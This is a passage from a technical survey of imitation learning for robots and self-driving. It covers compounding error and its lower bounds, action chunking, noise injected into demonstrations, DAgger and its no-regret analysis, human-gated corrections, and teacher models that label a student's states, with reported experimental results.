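Errors can grow even in a system that settles down by itself. The proof uses two systems with two-dimensional states, and the demonstrations near the target show movement along only one of the two directions, in which the systems and their experts are identical. Doing nothing would keep either system stable, but it would not copy the expert. Copying the expert in the demonstrated direction cancels a coupling between the two directions that had kept the first system stable. The learner still has to choose how to react to deviations in the other direction, and it faces the same difficulty as in the one-line example. The factors by which the two systems multiply a deviation are more than 2 apart, so at least one of them lies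 outside the range from −1 to 1, and the deviation grows in that system.

The second lower bound drops the requirement that the system be stable without feedback, although the expert still stabilises it. The extra cost is then at least a constant times 2^T · ε_n, again up to a cap, for every offline method, including those whose policies react abruptly, act at random or remember the whole run. Since 2^20 is about a million, an error of one millionth can reach the cap within 20 steps. The construction needs a state with many dimensions, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of T.

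Both results also cover offline reinforcement learning, where the learner knows the reward, and methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations without interacting with the environment. The results depend on the learner not knowing how the system responds to actions. If it knew, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable.

These are worst cases, and the problem can be much milder in ordinary tasks. Walker2d also has continuous actions, yet the imitators that Foster and colleagues trained on it fell short of the expert by about the same amount at all horizons. Simchowitz and colleagues did observe the failure when they trained networks on their own difficult but stable system. As they trained a plain BC policy, its validation loss kept falling while its performance in use got worse. Purely random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damped them.

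The first bound depends on the restriction to simple policies. In the one-line example, a policy could alternate between a = −1.1s and a = +1.1s. One of the two is correct, so the state reaches the target within two steps and stays there. A policy with memory could compare the first two states, work out the sign of c and choose the correct action. These strategies are specific to the example, but Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that some popular robot policies may benefit from similar effects. One is Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random numbers and can therefore vary its randomness with the state. It did better than plain BC in their tests.

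They also prove that if the expert stabilises the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path, plain BC is sufficient and errors grow by a factor that is only linear in T.

### Action chunking

A policy with *action chunking* observes the state once, chooses the next several actions and carries them all out before it observes the state again. Zhang and colleagues show why this can help, even though ignoring what happens during a chunk seems risky. The policy cannot react wrongly to its own deviation until the chunk ends, and if the system is stable without feedback, the deviation shrinks in the meantime.

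Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy responds to a deviation with a chunk of actions that first makes it five times larger, after which the system shrinks it by 10% per step. After 16 steps the deviation is 5 × 0.9^16, or 0.93 times its original size, so a policy that commits to 16 actions at a time reduces it slightly with every chunk. If the chunk first made the deviation 50 times larger, 38 steps would be enough. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the initial factor, so fairly short chunks can turn growth into decay.

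Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chunks are long enough, the error over a whole run is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on T. They measure error by the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's states and actions, capped at each step. The proof also assumes that the chunks are ones some policy would produce in an imagined system that the policy keeps stable. The imagined system need not resemble the real one.

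The robot must carry out the chunk, not just predict it. A policy that predicts 16 actions but carries out only the first before predicting again still reacts at every step, so the first lower bound still applies. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that hangs up a tool. They trained policies to predict between 4 and 32 actions and varied how many the robot carried out. Carrying out more actions raised the success rate considerably, up to a point, while longer predictions alone helped less. The demonstrations came from a deterministic neural network that saw the full state, so the benefit could not come from hesitations or hidden knowledge in human demonstrations.

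Chunking suited the arm because the policy commanded positions and a fast low-level controller moved the arm to them, which makes the system stable without feedback from the policy. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking badly damaged performance there. This agrees with the second lower bound, which holds whatever form the policy takes.

### Noise during the demonstrations

When a system is unstable without feedback, the demonstrations have to change. The simplest way is to add noise to the expert's actions. At each step the expert chooses an action a, but the machine carries out a + σz, where z is a random vector and σ sets the strength of the noise. The recorded label is still a. The noise pushes the machine slightly off its path, and the expert's next actions show how to return. Pomerleau's shifted camera images in ALVINN served the same purpose, but with added noise the expert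 supplies the corrections.

In the one-line example, a disturbance of one millimetre is enough to reveal the sign of c, because the expert responds with −1.1 millimetres if c is positive and +1.1 millimetres if it is negative.

Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to only some of the demonstrations, for instance half. If all of them are noisy, the recordings may never include the states that an undisturbed expert visits. They give an example in which the expert moves to a target in one step and then stays there. Under noise, the recorded states are scattered around the target, and if the state has many dimensions, nearly all of them lie some distance from it. A policy can then match the expert in every recorded state and still act wrongly at the target, with an error that grows with σ². A single undisturbed demonstration would reveal this error.

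For the mixture, they prove that the error over a whole run is at most on the order of

(T/σ²) × the error on the demonstrations

so the growth is linear in T instead of exponential. The expert must stabilise the system, and both the dynamics and the policies must be smooth. Stronger noise gives a better bound, because it makes mistakes in the learned corrections easier to detect, but only up to a limit set by how smooth the system is.

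Random noise can be enough because it affects the machine through its actions, just as a policy's mistakes do. Noise moves the state furthest in the directions where action errors have the largest effect, which is where the learner most needs examples. So the demonstrations do not have to cover every possible deviation.

Recording the intended action is essential. In HalfCheetah, noise with σ = 1 changed each joint command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Policies trained on the disturbed actions failed badly, while those trained on the intended actions improved.

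### HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Zhang and colleagues compared plain noise with two methods that collect data in several rounds, DAgger and DART. In DAgger, the expert labels states that the learner has reached. DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, disturbs the expert like plain noise does, but adjusts the noise between rounds to resemble the current policy's errors. Plain noise needs only one round of collection, before any policy exists.

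The tasks were HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated human figure that falls over easily. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each run lasted up to 300 steps. Every method could collect the same number of trajectories, which DAgger and DART divided into five rounds. In HalfCheetah, strong enough noise did much better than plain BC and about as well as DAgger and DART.

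In Humanoid, plain noise gave reliable results, while DAgger and DART could do worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's weaker results to poor rollouts by the learned policies. A Humanoid run ends when the figure falls, so a policy that falls early supplies few states, and in many of those the fall probably can no longer be prevented. They attribute DART's weaker results to adjusting the noise too aggressively.

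The comparison shows that the learner's own states are not always the most useful ones to label, especially early in training, but it does not show that noise is better than DAgger in general. Both tasks are simulations, and the Humanoid graph has no error bars. The experts were programs that can respond to a disturbance immediately and as often as needed. Zhang and colleagues do not settle how much repeated interaction with the expert adds, and they warn that uniform noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous robots.

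### Changing only the training

Two further methods leave both the demonstrations and the form of the policy as they are. The first adds a penalty for instability. In *Stable-BC* (2024), Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues consider the difference z between the robot's current state and a recorded one. As long as z is small, it changes approximately according to

dz/dt = A·z

The matrix A depends on the dynamics and on how strongly the policy reacts to changes in the state. The difference shrinks to zero if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. (When z is a single number, this means that A is negative.) The training loss is the usual squared imitation error plus a penalty for every eigenvalue with a positive real part. The imitation error is needed because a policy could also achieve stability by coming to rest and never finishing the task.

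Computing A requires a model of the dynamics, which the learner lacks in the setting of Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bounds. Mehta and colleagues also give a version of Stable-BC for cases where the robot's own dynamics are known but those of its surroundings are not, such as air hockey without a model of the puck's motion. This version penalises instability in the robot's own motion and strong reactions to its surroundings. The second penalty has a drawback, because the robot must react to the puck to hit it. The guarantee is also weaker, because the bound on the robot's deviation can grow exponentially with time unless its reaction to the surroundings is close to zero. Mehta and colleagues report that Stable-BC outperformed the methods they compared it with, in simulation and in air hockey with a real robot arm.

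The second method changes how much each recorded state counts. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*. They are concerned with recordings that misrepresent the expert's own state distribution, for example because a camera in one room records more often than a camera in another. The program looks for the weighting of the recorded states under which the current policy does worst, and then trains the policy on that weighting. In symbols,

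minimise over π the maximum over d of 𝔼[ℓ(s, π)] − α·D(d, d_D), with s drawn from d

where d_D is the distribution of the recorded data, D measures how far d is from it, and α sets how much that distance counts. Without further restrictions, the program could put all the weight on a single difficult state. Seo and colleagues therefore allow only distributions that some policy could actually produce by acting in the environment. In their experiments with unbalanced recordings, the method outperformed earlier offline methods.

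This method needs no rollouts, unlike ALICE, the reweighting method of Spencer and colleagues, because it guards against a range of possible distributions. Neither method can give weight to a state that is missing from the recordings. In the one-line example, every recording shows the target, so no weighting would reveal the sign of c.

### Why chunking helps in practice

Action chunking is now common in robot learning, and engineers often attribute its success to limiting compounding error. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (August 2026). They suspected that chunking helps mainly because demonstrators act on information that the policy cannot see. For example, a person may pause for a second before inserting a part. A policy that sees only the last two camera images cannot tell how long it has been pausing, so it may pause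 forever. Committing to a chunk of actions makes it more likely to get past the pause.

In their main task, a simulated robot had to screw a leg onto a table. The policies predicted 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them. Carrying out a medium number worked best with human demonstrations, but carrying out only one worked best with demonstrations from a scripted expert that used only information available to the policy. When the researchers added pauses, repeated alignment movements and hidden plans to the script, a medium number worked best again. Three other simulated tasks showed the same difference between human demonstrations and experts without hidden information.

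They then tested whether chunking helps mainly by limiting compounding error. If it does, chunking should become less useful once the training data cover more of the states the policy reaches. With 100 demonstrations from the expert without hidden information, carrying out four actions worked best, which suggests that compounding error mattered. With 200 or more demonstrations, the advantage disappeared, and more data changed the best number of actions only slightly.

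Corrections in the learner's own failed runs had a similarly small effect. A person marked when each run went wrong, and the scripted expert took over from there. After three rounds of 40 corrections each, the best number of actions had fallen slightly for the expert without hidden information and had not noticeably changed for the expert with it. The corrections fixed missed insertions but not endless pausing or repeated alignment, because they contained the same hidden behaviour. Adding noise during the demonstrations raised success in some settings, but Zeng and colleagues do not consider that experiment a clean test.

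Giving the policy a longer history of images was more effective. With 16 or 20 images instead of 2, policies trained on human demonstrations of the table task did best when they carried out only one or two actions before observing again. In a real-world test, a robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle. It succeeded in 90% of trials with eight images and two actions at a time, compared with a best result of 75% with two images, which it reached with eight actions at a time. There were only 20 trials per setting, so the difference could be due to chance, but longer histories also helped in simulation.

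These findings limit the practical importance of the theory of Zhang and colleagues without contradicting it. The theory concerns the worst systems, and Zeng and colleagues used Diffusion Policies, which are not simple in the sense of the first lower bound. The two groups disagree about the tool-hanging task, where chunking helped although the expert had no hidden information. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it helped because there were too few demonstrations, or because keeping only the successful runs of an expert that often failed had introduced hidden information. In the same month, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues published *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), which reports matching the performance of action chunking without explicit chunking, both in simulation and on real robots. Zeng and colleagues summarise that paper's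 explanation as including both hidden information in the demonstrations and compounding error.

### When the learner's own states are still needed

The second lower bound means that for some unstable systems, undisturbed demonstrations are not enough, whatever the learning method. The missing information can come from sources other than the learner. In the one-line example, that information is the sign of c, which a model of the dynamics or one disturbed demonstration would provide. A learner's rollout would also provide it, since a single step from a known deviation shows which way the system moves. Where an engineer can safely disturb the expert, adding noise is often easier than using learner rollouts, because nobody has to run a half-trained policy on a real machine.

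However, noise covers only states near the expert's path, because the expert corrects each disturbance as it comes. A policy that always steers slightly too far to the left pushes the car the same way at every step, and a policy that keeps braking can leave the car standing in the road. Randomly disturbing a competent driver would rarely produce either situation. The guarantee for noise also does not cover tasks with abrupt changes, such as a part that suddenly slips, and in some tasks nobody would want to disturb the expert. In these cases, the surest way to find out which states the policy reaches is to let it act, and someone then has to decide what it should have done in those states.

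## DAgger: asking the expert about states the learner reached

In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the learner acts, the expert gives the correct action for every state the learner reached, and the next policy trains on these labels together with all the earlier ones. DAgger ends with a single policy that makes every decision. Ross and colleagues designed it to improve on two older methods by Ross and Bagnell, which both used several policies. One trained a separate policy for each time step, in order, so that the policy for step 50 learned from states that the first 49 policies had produced. A 600-step drive would need 600 policies. The other method, SMILe, kept the policies from all rounds and picked one at random at every step, so poor policies went on choosing some of the actions.

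### The algorithm

Write π̂_i for the learner's policy in round i. The steps are:

1. Start with an empty data pool D and any policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, let the expert and the learner share control. At each time step the expert chooses the action with probability β_i, and otherwise π̂_i chooses it. Call this mixed policy π_i.
3. Run π_i for one or more runs of T steps and record every state it visits.
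4. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of these states, which gives a set D_i of pairs (state, expert's action).
5. Add D_i to D.
6. Train the next policy, π̂_{i+1}, on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

The *mixing weight* β is usually 1 in the first round, which makes that round plain behavioural cloning. After that, β may drop to zero at once or shrink gradually, for example by half in each round. Letting the expert choose some of the actions in the early rounds keeps the pool from filling with states that only a very poor policy would reach. The theory requires only that the average of β over all rounds tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

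A DAgger policy never trains on its own actions, even when most of its training states come from its own driving, because the expert labels every state. Suppose a car has drifted to the right and the policy steers further right. DAgger adds the view from the right-hand side of the lane to the training set, paired with the human's leftward steering angle. The policy's own angle determines where the car goes next, but it isn't used as a label.

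### No-regret learning

Retraining changes which states the policy reaches, so the learner faces a new problem in each round. To show that this process can still produce a good policy, Ross and colleagues use the theory of *online learning*, which describes a game played in rounds. In round i, the player chooses a policy π̂_i before seeing the loss function ℓ_i, which assigns a loss to every possible policy. The player then incurs the loss ℓ_i(π̂_i). The loss functions may change arbitrarily between rounds, and an adversary may even choose them.

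Under these rules no player can be sure of a low loss. A player can, however, hope to do nearly as well as someone who had seen all the loss functions in advance but had to use the same policy in every round. The average *regret* is the gap between the two:

regret = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π̂_i) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π)

A strategy is *no-regret* if this gap is at most some γ_N that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds N grows.

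A simple strategy, *follow the leader*, is to choose the policy with the lowest total loss so far. Suppose the player names a number between 0 and 1, then sees a target and incurs a loss equal to the squared difference. The leader is the average of all past targets. After 100 rounds, one more target can move that average by only about a hundredth, so the player's choices change less and less, and the regret falls roughly as (log N)/N.

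This works because the squared loss is *strongly convex*, which means it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, so a single new round cannot move the minimum far. Without that property the strategy can fail. Suppose there are only two policies, A and B. A's losses are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and B's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. After every round, the policy with the lower total has a loss of 1 in the next round. The player therefore has a loss of 1 in every round after the first, although using either policy throughout would have given an average loss of about ½ per round.

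### From low regret to a good policy

DAgger fits this game if the loss function for round i is the average loss over the states reached in that round:

ℓ_i(π) = 𝔼[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d_{π_i}

DAgger trains on the whole pool, so each round it picks the policy with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far. This is the online learning algorithm Follow-the-Leader. Its regret bound holds for every sequence of loss functions, including one influenced by the learner's own choices.

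The proof is easiest to see when the learner chooses all the actions. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, which is the second term in the definition of regret. Then

lowest loss of any π̂_i on its own states
≤ average of these losses over the N rounds
≤ ε_N + γ_N

The first inequality holds because the smallest of several numbers cannot exceed their average. The second is the no-regret property, since each policy's loss on its own states is the player's loss in that round. At least one policy in the sequence therefore has a low loss on the states it reaches itself, which behavioural cloning does not ensure. This policy may not be the last one, so the algorithm ends by choosing among all of them.

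If the expert still takes some of the actions, the recorded states differ slightly from those the learner would reach alone. The chance that the expert acts at least once in T steps is at most Tβ_i, so the difference vanishes as β_i approaches zero. When β falls by a constant factor in each round, the difference adds only a term of order (log T)/N to the bound.

A policy with one-step error ε_π on its own states costs at most uTε_π more than the expert, as an earlier section showed. Putting ε_N + γ_N in place of ε_π gives an extra cost of uTε_N + uTγ_N. After roughly uT rounds, ignoring logarithms, γ_N is about 1/(uT), and the second term no longer grows with the horizon. The result is

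J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) stands for a quantity that does not depend on T. The recoverability constant u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert makes every later decision. For a 600-step drive with u = 1 and ε_N = 0.001, the middle term is 0.6, whereas the T²ε bound for behavioural cloning with the same error rate is 360. The comparison flatters DAgger somewhat, because ε_N covers the learner's mistakes as well as the expert's tidy driving and will often be larger than ε.

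This version of the theorem assumes unlimited rollouts in every round. With only a few per round, the number of rounds the proof needs grows with u²T², although Ross and colleagues expect a finer analysis could reduce this to nearly linear growth in T. The proof also needs a strongly convex loss or some other no-regret method. Squared loss with a penalty on large weights is strongly convex for a linear policy, but generally not for a neural network. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the bounds depend on a low loss being achievable at the visited states and do not guarantee performance with finite data.

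### When no policy fits all the data

If the policy class contains a deterministic expert, ε_N is zero. Otherwise, a single policy has to trade off errors across all the pooled data, including situations that only the weak early policies reached. The learner can then have zero regret and still perform poorly, because the best policy in hindsight also performs poorly.

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example in which DAgger never recovers from a bad start. A robot makes three left-or-right decisions, and it can only follow the policy "always left" or "always right". The expert goes left first, then left twice more on the left branch or right twice on the right branch. In a quarter of runs, a first move to the left accidentally puts the robot on the right branch. "Always left"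 therefore averages half a mistake per run, and "always right" averages one.

Suppose DAgger begins with a single demonstration that happens to include a slip. Its labels are left, right, right, so "always right" fits best. The learner goes right, the expert labels the new states left, right, right, and the majority never changes. The regret is zero and ε_N is one third, so the guarantee holds, but the learner has settled on the worse policy. More plain demonstrations would have corrected this, since three in four of them consist only of lefts. Starting with more demonstrations makes this outcome less likely, and a policy that could distinguish the branches would avoid it.

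DAgger can nevertheless help most when the policy class is limited. In 100 randomly generated grid mazes, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger beat plain demonstrations when the policy was a linear classifier, but the two did equally well when it was a deep decision tree that could represent the expert. Similarly, Spencer and colleagues later found that behavioural cloning needs little help in the easy regime. In another simulation, a linear policy had to steer a point mass to a target, and its mistakes led into a region where the mass was four times as heavy. No linear policy suited both regions. DAgger did not match the expert, but training on demonstrations did, because they stayed in the first region. Whether the extra states help a limited policy depends on whether it still has to handle them once it has learned the task.

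### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting, always with linear models. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the policy steered from a small colour image of the track. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person provided the correct steering. Training lasted 20 rounds, each adding one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 5 rounds, DAgger's policy almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. SMILe's policy still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. Adding more laps driven by the expert did not help behavioural cloning, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes.

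The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each move. The learner chose which buttons to press from a description of the screen. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings did not show what to do when Mario was right against one. The cloned player often got stuck there because it failed to jump, and more recordings of the planner did not help. DAgger's rollouts repeatedly included this position, each time with the planner's label, and the player learned to free itself. It eventually covered about 3,000 units of stages that were 4,200 to 4,300 units long, with slight differences between mixing schedules.

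In the handwriting task, a program read words letter by letter, using its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. The dataset had about 6,600 words, and the score was the share of letters read correctly in words kept out of training. A version that ignored the previous letter scored 82%. Using the previous letter, but training only with correct ones, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger trained with the program's own guesses for the previous letter, including the wrong ones, and reached 85.5%. The gain is modest, but a mistake could change only the 26 features of the next input that encoded the previous letter, not its 128 pixels.

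The labels in the last two experiments were easy to obtain because the correct letters were already in the data set and the planner could label any number of states in any situation. A person labelling the states of a moving robot has no existing labels to use, and can't label an unlimited number of states or handle every situation.

### Labelling without control

In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) used DAgger to teach a 420-gram drone with one camera to avoid trees. After the first round, the drone flew under its own policy while a pilot moved a joystick that had no effect on the drone. The program recorded the joystick position as the label.

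The pilots found this hard. They could tell whether to go left or right, but without seeing the drone respond they often steered too sharply, and the policy began to do the same. The researchers therefore drew a line on the camera image to show roughly where the current command would take the drone. The pilots also reacted late when the drone did something unexpected, so the researchers let them label a recording afterwards, played at a third of its original speed. DAgger also requires labels for every state the policy reaches, including crashes, but the pilot could take over or force a landing, which kept the most dangerous states out of the data. The guarantee still holds if the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe states.

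After three rounds, the drone flew an average of 40 metres between failures in dense forest, compared with about 80 for the pilot. In a park with fewer trees, it flew about 50 metres, while the pilot had flown more than 220 without hitting anything. Expert labels could not have prevented many of the park failures. The tree was outside the camera's view in 29% of all park failures, and another 32% involved branches and leaves that are hard to see in the images.

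Laskey and colleagues compared such labelling with giving more demonstrations. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then 40 more, and also labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts in two DAgger rounds of 20. To label an attempt, they watched it at half speed and marked the correct movement with a mouse. Policies trained with the additional demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of tests, and those trained with the labels in about 40%. Five participants then used the mouse to try to reproduce movements they had just made with the controller. The correlation between the mouse and controller movements was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm.

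This was a pilot study of one task, and the labels were not the only problem. The robot's failed attempts also led to situations that needed complicated recoveries, such as backing away from the cluster, and the networks predicted the labels in this data less accurately. Still, DAgger's theory treats the expert's label as correct by definition, and the study shows how much a person's labels can differ from their own behaviour.

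### Letting the human take over

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that sharing control through β makes labelling harder still. If a coin toss at every time step decides whether the driver's command takes effect, the steering seems to lag, and drivers start to overcorrect. Their alternative, *human-gated DAgger*, lets the driver decide who is in control:

- The learner acts while the human watches.
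- When the human judges that the learner has left the safe states, the human takes over completely, steers back and then returns control.
- Only the human's actions during these recoveries enter the data pool, alongside the original demonstrations.
- After each round, the next policy trains on the whole pool.

This solves two problems, because the human can prevent accidents and because every label is an action the human carried out and could feel the effect of.

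Kelly and colleagues tested the human-gated version on a two-lane road with parked cars about every 30 metres. All methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labels, and added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than behavioural cloning or DAgger. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when β had fallen and the human had less control. The researchers then tested the policies in a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the human-gated policy did neither. The researchers caution that there was too little driving for statistical significance.

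The moments at which people take over can also help identify states where the learner is more likely to crash. The learner in these experiments was a group of networks, and Kelly and colleagues used the networks' disagreement about an action as a measure of *doubt*. They set a threshold at the average doubt during the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in states above the threshold as when it started in states below it.

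Human gating loses part of DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because the proof needs labels for states drawn from the learner's own distribution. The learner determines where each recovery starts, but the human's driving determines the states that follow. If a car drifts for three seconds before the driver reacts, the training data contains the return to the lane but not the drift, so the next policy may learn to correct a drift without learning to avoid it. The method also requires someone who can recognise danger and react in time, and Kelly and colleagues accept that this rules out some tasks.

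The program can trigger the request for help instead. ThriftyDAgger, as *Physical AI* describes it, requests a takeover when a state looks unfamiliar or risky. A state counts as unfamiliar if several copies of the policy disagree, and as risky if the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. The human doesn't have to watch all the time, but the program has to detect its own failures.

### Human corrections on robots in 2025 and 2026

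By 2026, human-gated DAgger had become a common way to improve *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, gives the clearest evidence that corrections help more than further demonstrations. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised a partly trained model's success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of robot practice with human corrections (only 12 robot-hours even if four robots practised throughout) raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. In the main experiment, ten two-armed robots sent their experience to a shared model and received updated versions while they worked. After three hours, success rates were between 94% and 98% for restocking shelves, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

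Corrections for one task can also reduce the work for the next. In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to fold shirts, skirts, trousers and towels. They collected data in that order, which took 21.9, 8.4, 3.7 and 3.0 hours respectively. The model succeeded in 92.5% of trials on average, compared with 76.3% for a rival model. The rival also differed in design and earlier training, so the gap does not measure the effect of the corrections. Su and colleagues suggest deciding when to stop collecting data by tracking how often people intervene.

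In practice, corrections fall short of the expert labels that the theory assumes. *π∗0.6* (2025), a paper on a model from the company Physical Intelligence, notes that an intervention disrupts the task, that even skilled operators vary in quality, and that corrections fix large mistakes but not subtler faults such as slowness. Corrections can also pass on an expert's hidden habits, which is why they did not stop the endless pauses in Zeng and colleagues' experiments.

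When an operator takes over a robot hand with many joints, their fingers are rarely in the same position as the robot's, so the hand jerks into a new pose and may drop what it is holding. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) blends the operator's movements with the policy's instead of switching abruptly. Compared with a direct takeover, this removed 99.8% of the jitter and reduced failed grasps by 87.5%. *DexHiL* (2026) lets a person correct arm and hand together and gives these corrections priority in training. It reports success rates on average 25% higher than with offline training alone.

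Other methods try to get more from each correction. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes IntervenGen, which generates many interventions around a failure from a few human ones, and CR-DAgger, in which the operator nudges the robot while the policy keeps running. *SteerUMI* (2026) collects data without the robot by recording people using hand-held devices in situations unfamiliar to the policy.

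In the largest test so far, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used human-gated DAgger on groups of robots for five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone with its accessories. Average success rose from 36.3% to 81.0%, measured on robots that had not supplied any training data. Human correction brought the policy only to about the average success rate of the people who operated the robots by remote control, although on individual tasks the policy could be several points better or worse than they were.

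On the three hardest tasks, corrections from a single robot could leave the policy worse than before, possibly because it adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Larger groups of robots did better, but beyond a certain size the gains levelled off on two of these tasks, and performance declined on the third, assembling a stool. This may be because the operators could no longer watch every robot closely enough to step in when needed.

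## Using a stronger model to label the learner's states

A person can watch only a few robots at once, but if the expert is a program, an engineer can run it from any state the learner has reached, as often as necessary, and record its actions. Ross and colleagues used a planner this way to label states in Super Mario Bros., but it relied on an exact simulation of a simple game. In recent work the expert is more often a second trained model, called the *teacher*, and the learner is its *student*. The teacher may be larger, have had more training, or receive information that the student has to infer from a camera image.

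### A driving teacher that needs no images

Reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards by trial and error, can produce a very capable driver, but it may take millions of practice drives. For a policy that steers from camera images, a simulator must draw a new image for every decision, which makes so many drives unaffordable. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, avoid this cost by using two simulators, one of which draws no images:

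1. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning in the simulator without images. It receives the road map and the positions and speeds of nearby road users as numbers. It earns reward for progress along its route and pays penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. A collision does not end the run, so the teacher also learns to recover from bad situations.
2. The student has already learned to drive by behavioural cloning. It now drives in AlpaSim, a simulator that draws camera views from 3D reconstructions of real journeys.
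3. The program copies each state the student reaches into the teacher's simulator. The teacher drives on from there for the three or four seconds that the student's plan covers.
4. The teacher's positions during those seconds become the label.
5. The student trains on its recent rollouts to bring its planned positions closer to the teacher's, and then drives again.

Labelling by a stronger model takes up very little of each round. In one round with a student called VaVAM, the simulator took 524 seconds to run 32 scenes of 20 seconds each, the teacher took 13.5 seconds to label them, and the training update took 6 seconds. At ten decisions a second, the scenes required up to 6,400 labels. A person working at a third of real speed, as the drone pilots in the previous section did, would have taken about half an hour to label them.

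### What the teacher's labels improved

Da Col and colleagues trained VaVAM and a second student, LTFv6, on 1,669 scenes and tested them on 441 others. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the human's route. Otherwise the score depends on how much of the route the car completes. The table compares OPTED with the original students and with two other ways of training them further. "More BC" means further cloning of human drives in the same rendered scenes. The log-guided method, a version of RoaD, steers a straying student back to the recorded human path and uses that recovery as the label.

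| Student | Training | Scene score (%) | At-fault collisions (%) | Kilometres per infraction | Average distance from human path over 3 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFv6 | None (base model) | 26.5 | 10.2 | 0.23 | 4.34 |
| LTFv6 | More BC | 12.8 | 26.0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| LTFv6 | Log-guided | 32.9 | 17.1 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| LTFv6 | OPTED | 41.8 | 23.4 | 0.43 | 1.67 |
| VaVAM | None (base model) | 3.9 | 18.6 | 0.08 | 6.78 |
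| VaVAM | More BC | 25.2 | 12.8 | 0.18 | 4.43 |
| VaVAM | Log-guided | 30.7 | 11.0 | 0.22 | 4.92 |
| VaVAM | OPTED | 37.1 | 13.5 | 0.25 | 6.20 |

OPTED has the best scene score for both students. It raised VaVAM's score from 3.9 to 37.1, but more BC alone raised it to 25.2, so much of the improvement came from adapting to the rendered scenes rather than from the teacher's labels. For LTFv6, more BC cut the distance from the human path by 86% but halved the scene score, which again shows that imitation error is a poor measure of driving performance.

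LTFv6 also caused collisions in more than twice as many scenes after OPTED as before. Da Col and colleagues point out that scoring stops at a car's first failure, so a car that soon leaves the road has little chance to hit anything. OPTED nearly halved how often LTFv6 left the road, while the distance driven between collisions stayed about the same. So LTFv6 got better at staying on the road but not at avoiding other vehicles. The log-guided method caused fewer collisions with both students, and with LTFv6 it drove almost exactly as far per infraction as OPTED.

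Some failures had little to do with unfamiliar states. VaVAM does not receive its own speed as an input, so on fast roads it planned to drive much slower than the car was moving, and the controller braked suddenly and swerved. Limiting how hard the controller could brake and turn at the same time raised VaVAM's score after OPTED from 37.1 to 50.6, without further training.

In a separate experiment, students that received map data instead of images could also learn directly by reinforcement learning. OPTED needed 6,800 practice drives to reach 95% of the teacher's scene score, and reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million. But reinforcement learning eventually produced a student that drove 3.47 kilometres per infraction, compared with 3.17 for the teacher and 2.86 for the OPTED student. Reinforcement learning can produce a student that outperforms its teacher because it trains the student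 to maximise a reward, rather than mainly to match the teacher's labels.

### States that can still be rescued

A teacher's label is of little use if a crash is already unavoidable. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, measured how often this happens to SimLingo, a policy that drives from a front camera in the CARLA simulator. They simulated a standard expert program taking over at each of the last 20 frames before SimLingo's crashes. The expert would still have crashed from 45% of these states, partly because it responds to other road users mainly by braking. When they let it swerve and choose other speeds as well, the figure fell to 31%. This improved expert had a plan that avoided the crash in 95.4% of states between 1.6 and 2.0 seconds before impact, but in only 58.0% of those in the last 0.4 seconds.

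Before the expert takes over, RoG-DAgger therefore tests whether the car can still avoid a collision. When the expert program predicts a collision, it simulates full braking on the planned path. If braking would prevent the collision, the student keeps driving, because an early takeover would keep it from reaching the difficult states it needs training on. If braking would not be enough but another plan would work, the expert takes over and the program records its driving as training data. If no plan works and the collision is imminent, the car brakes.

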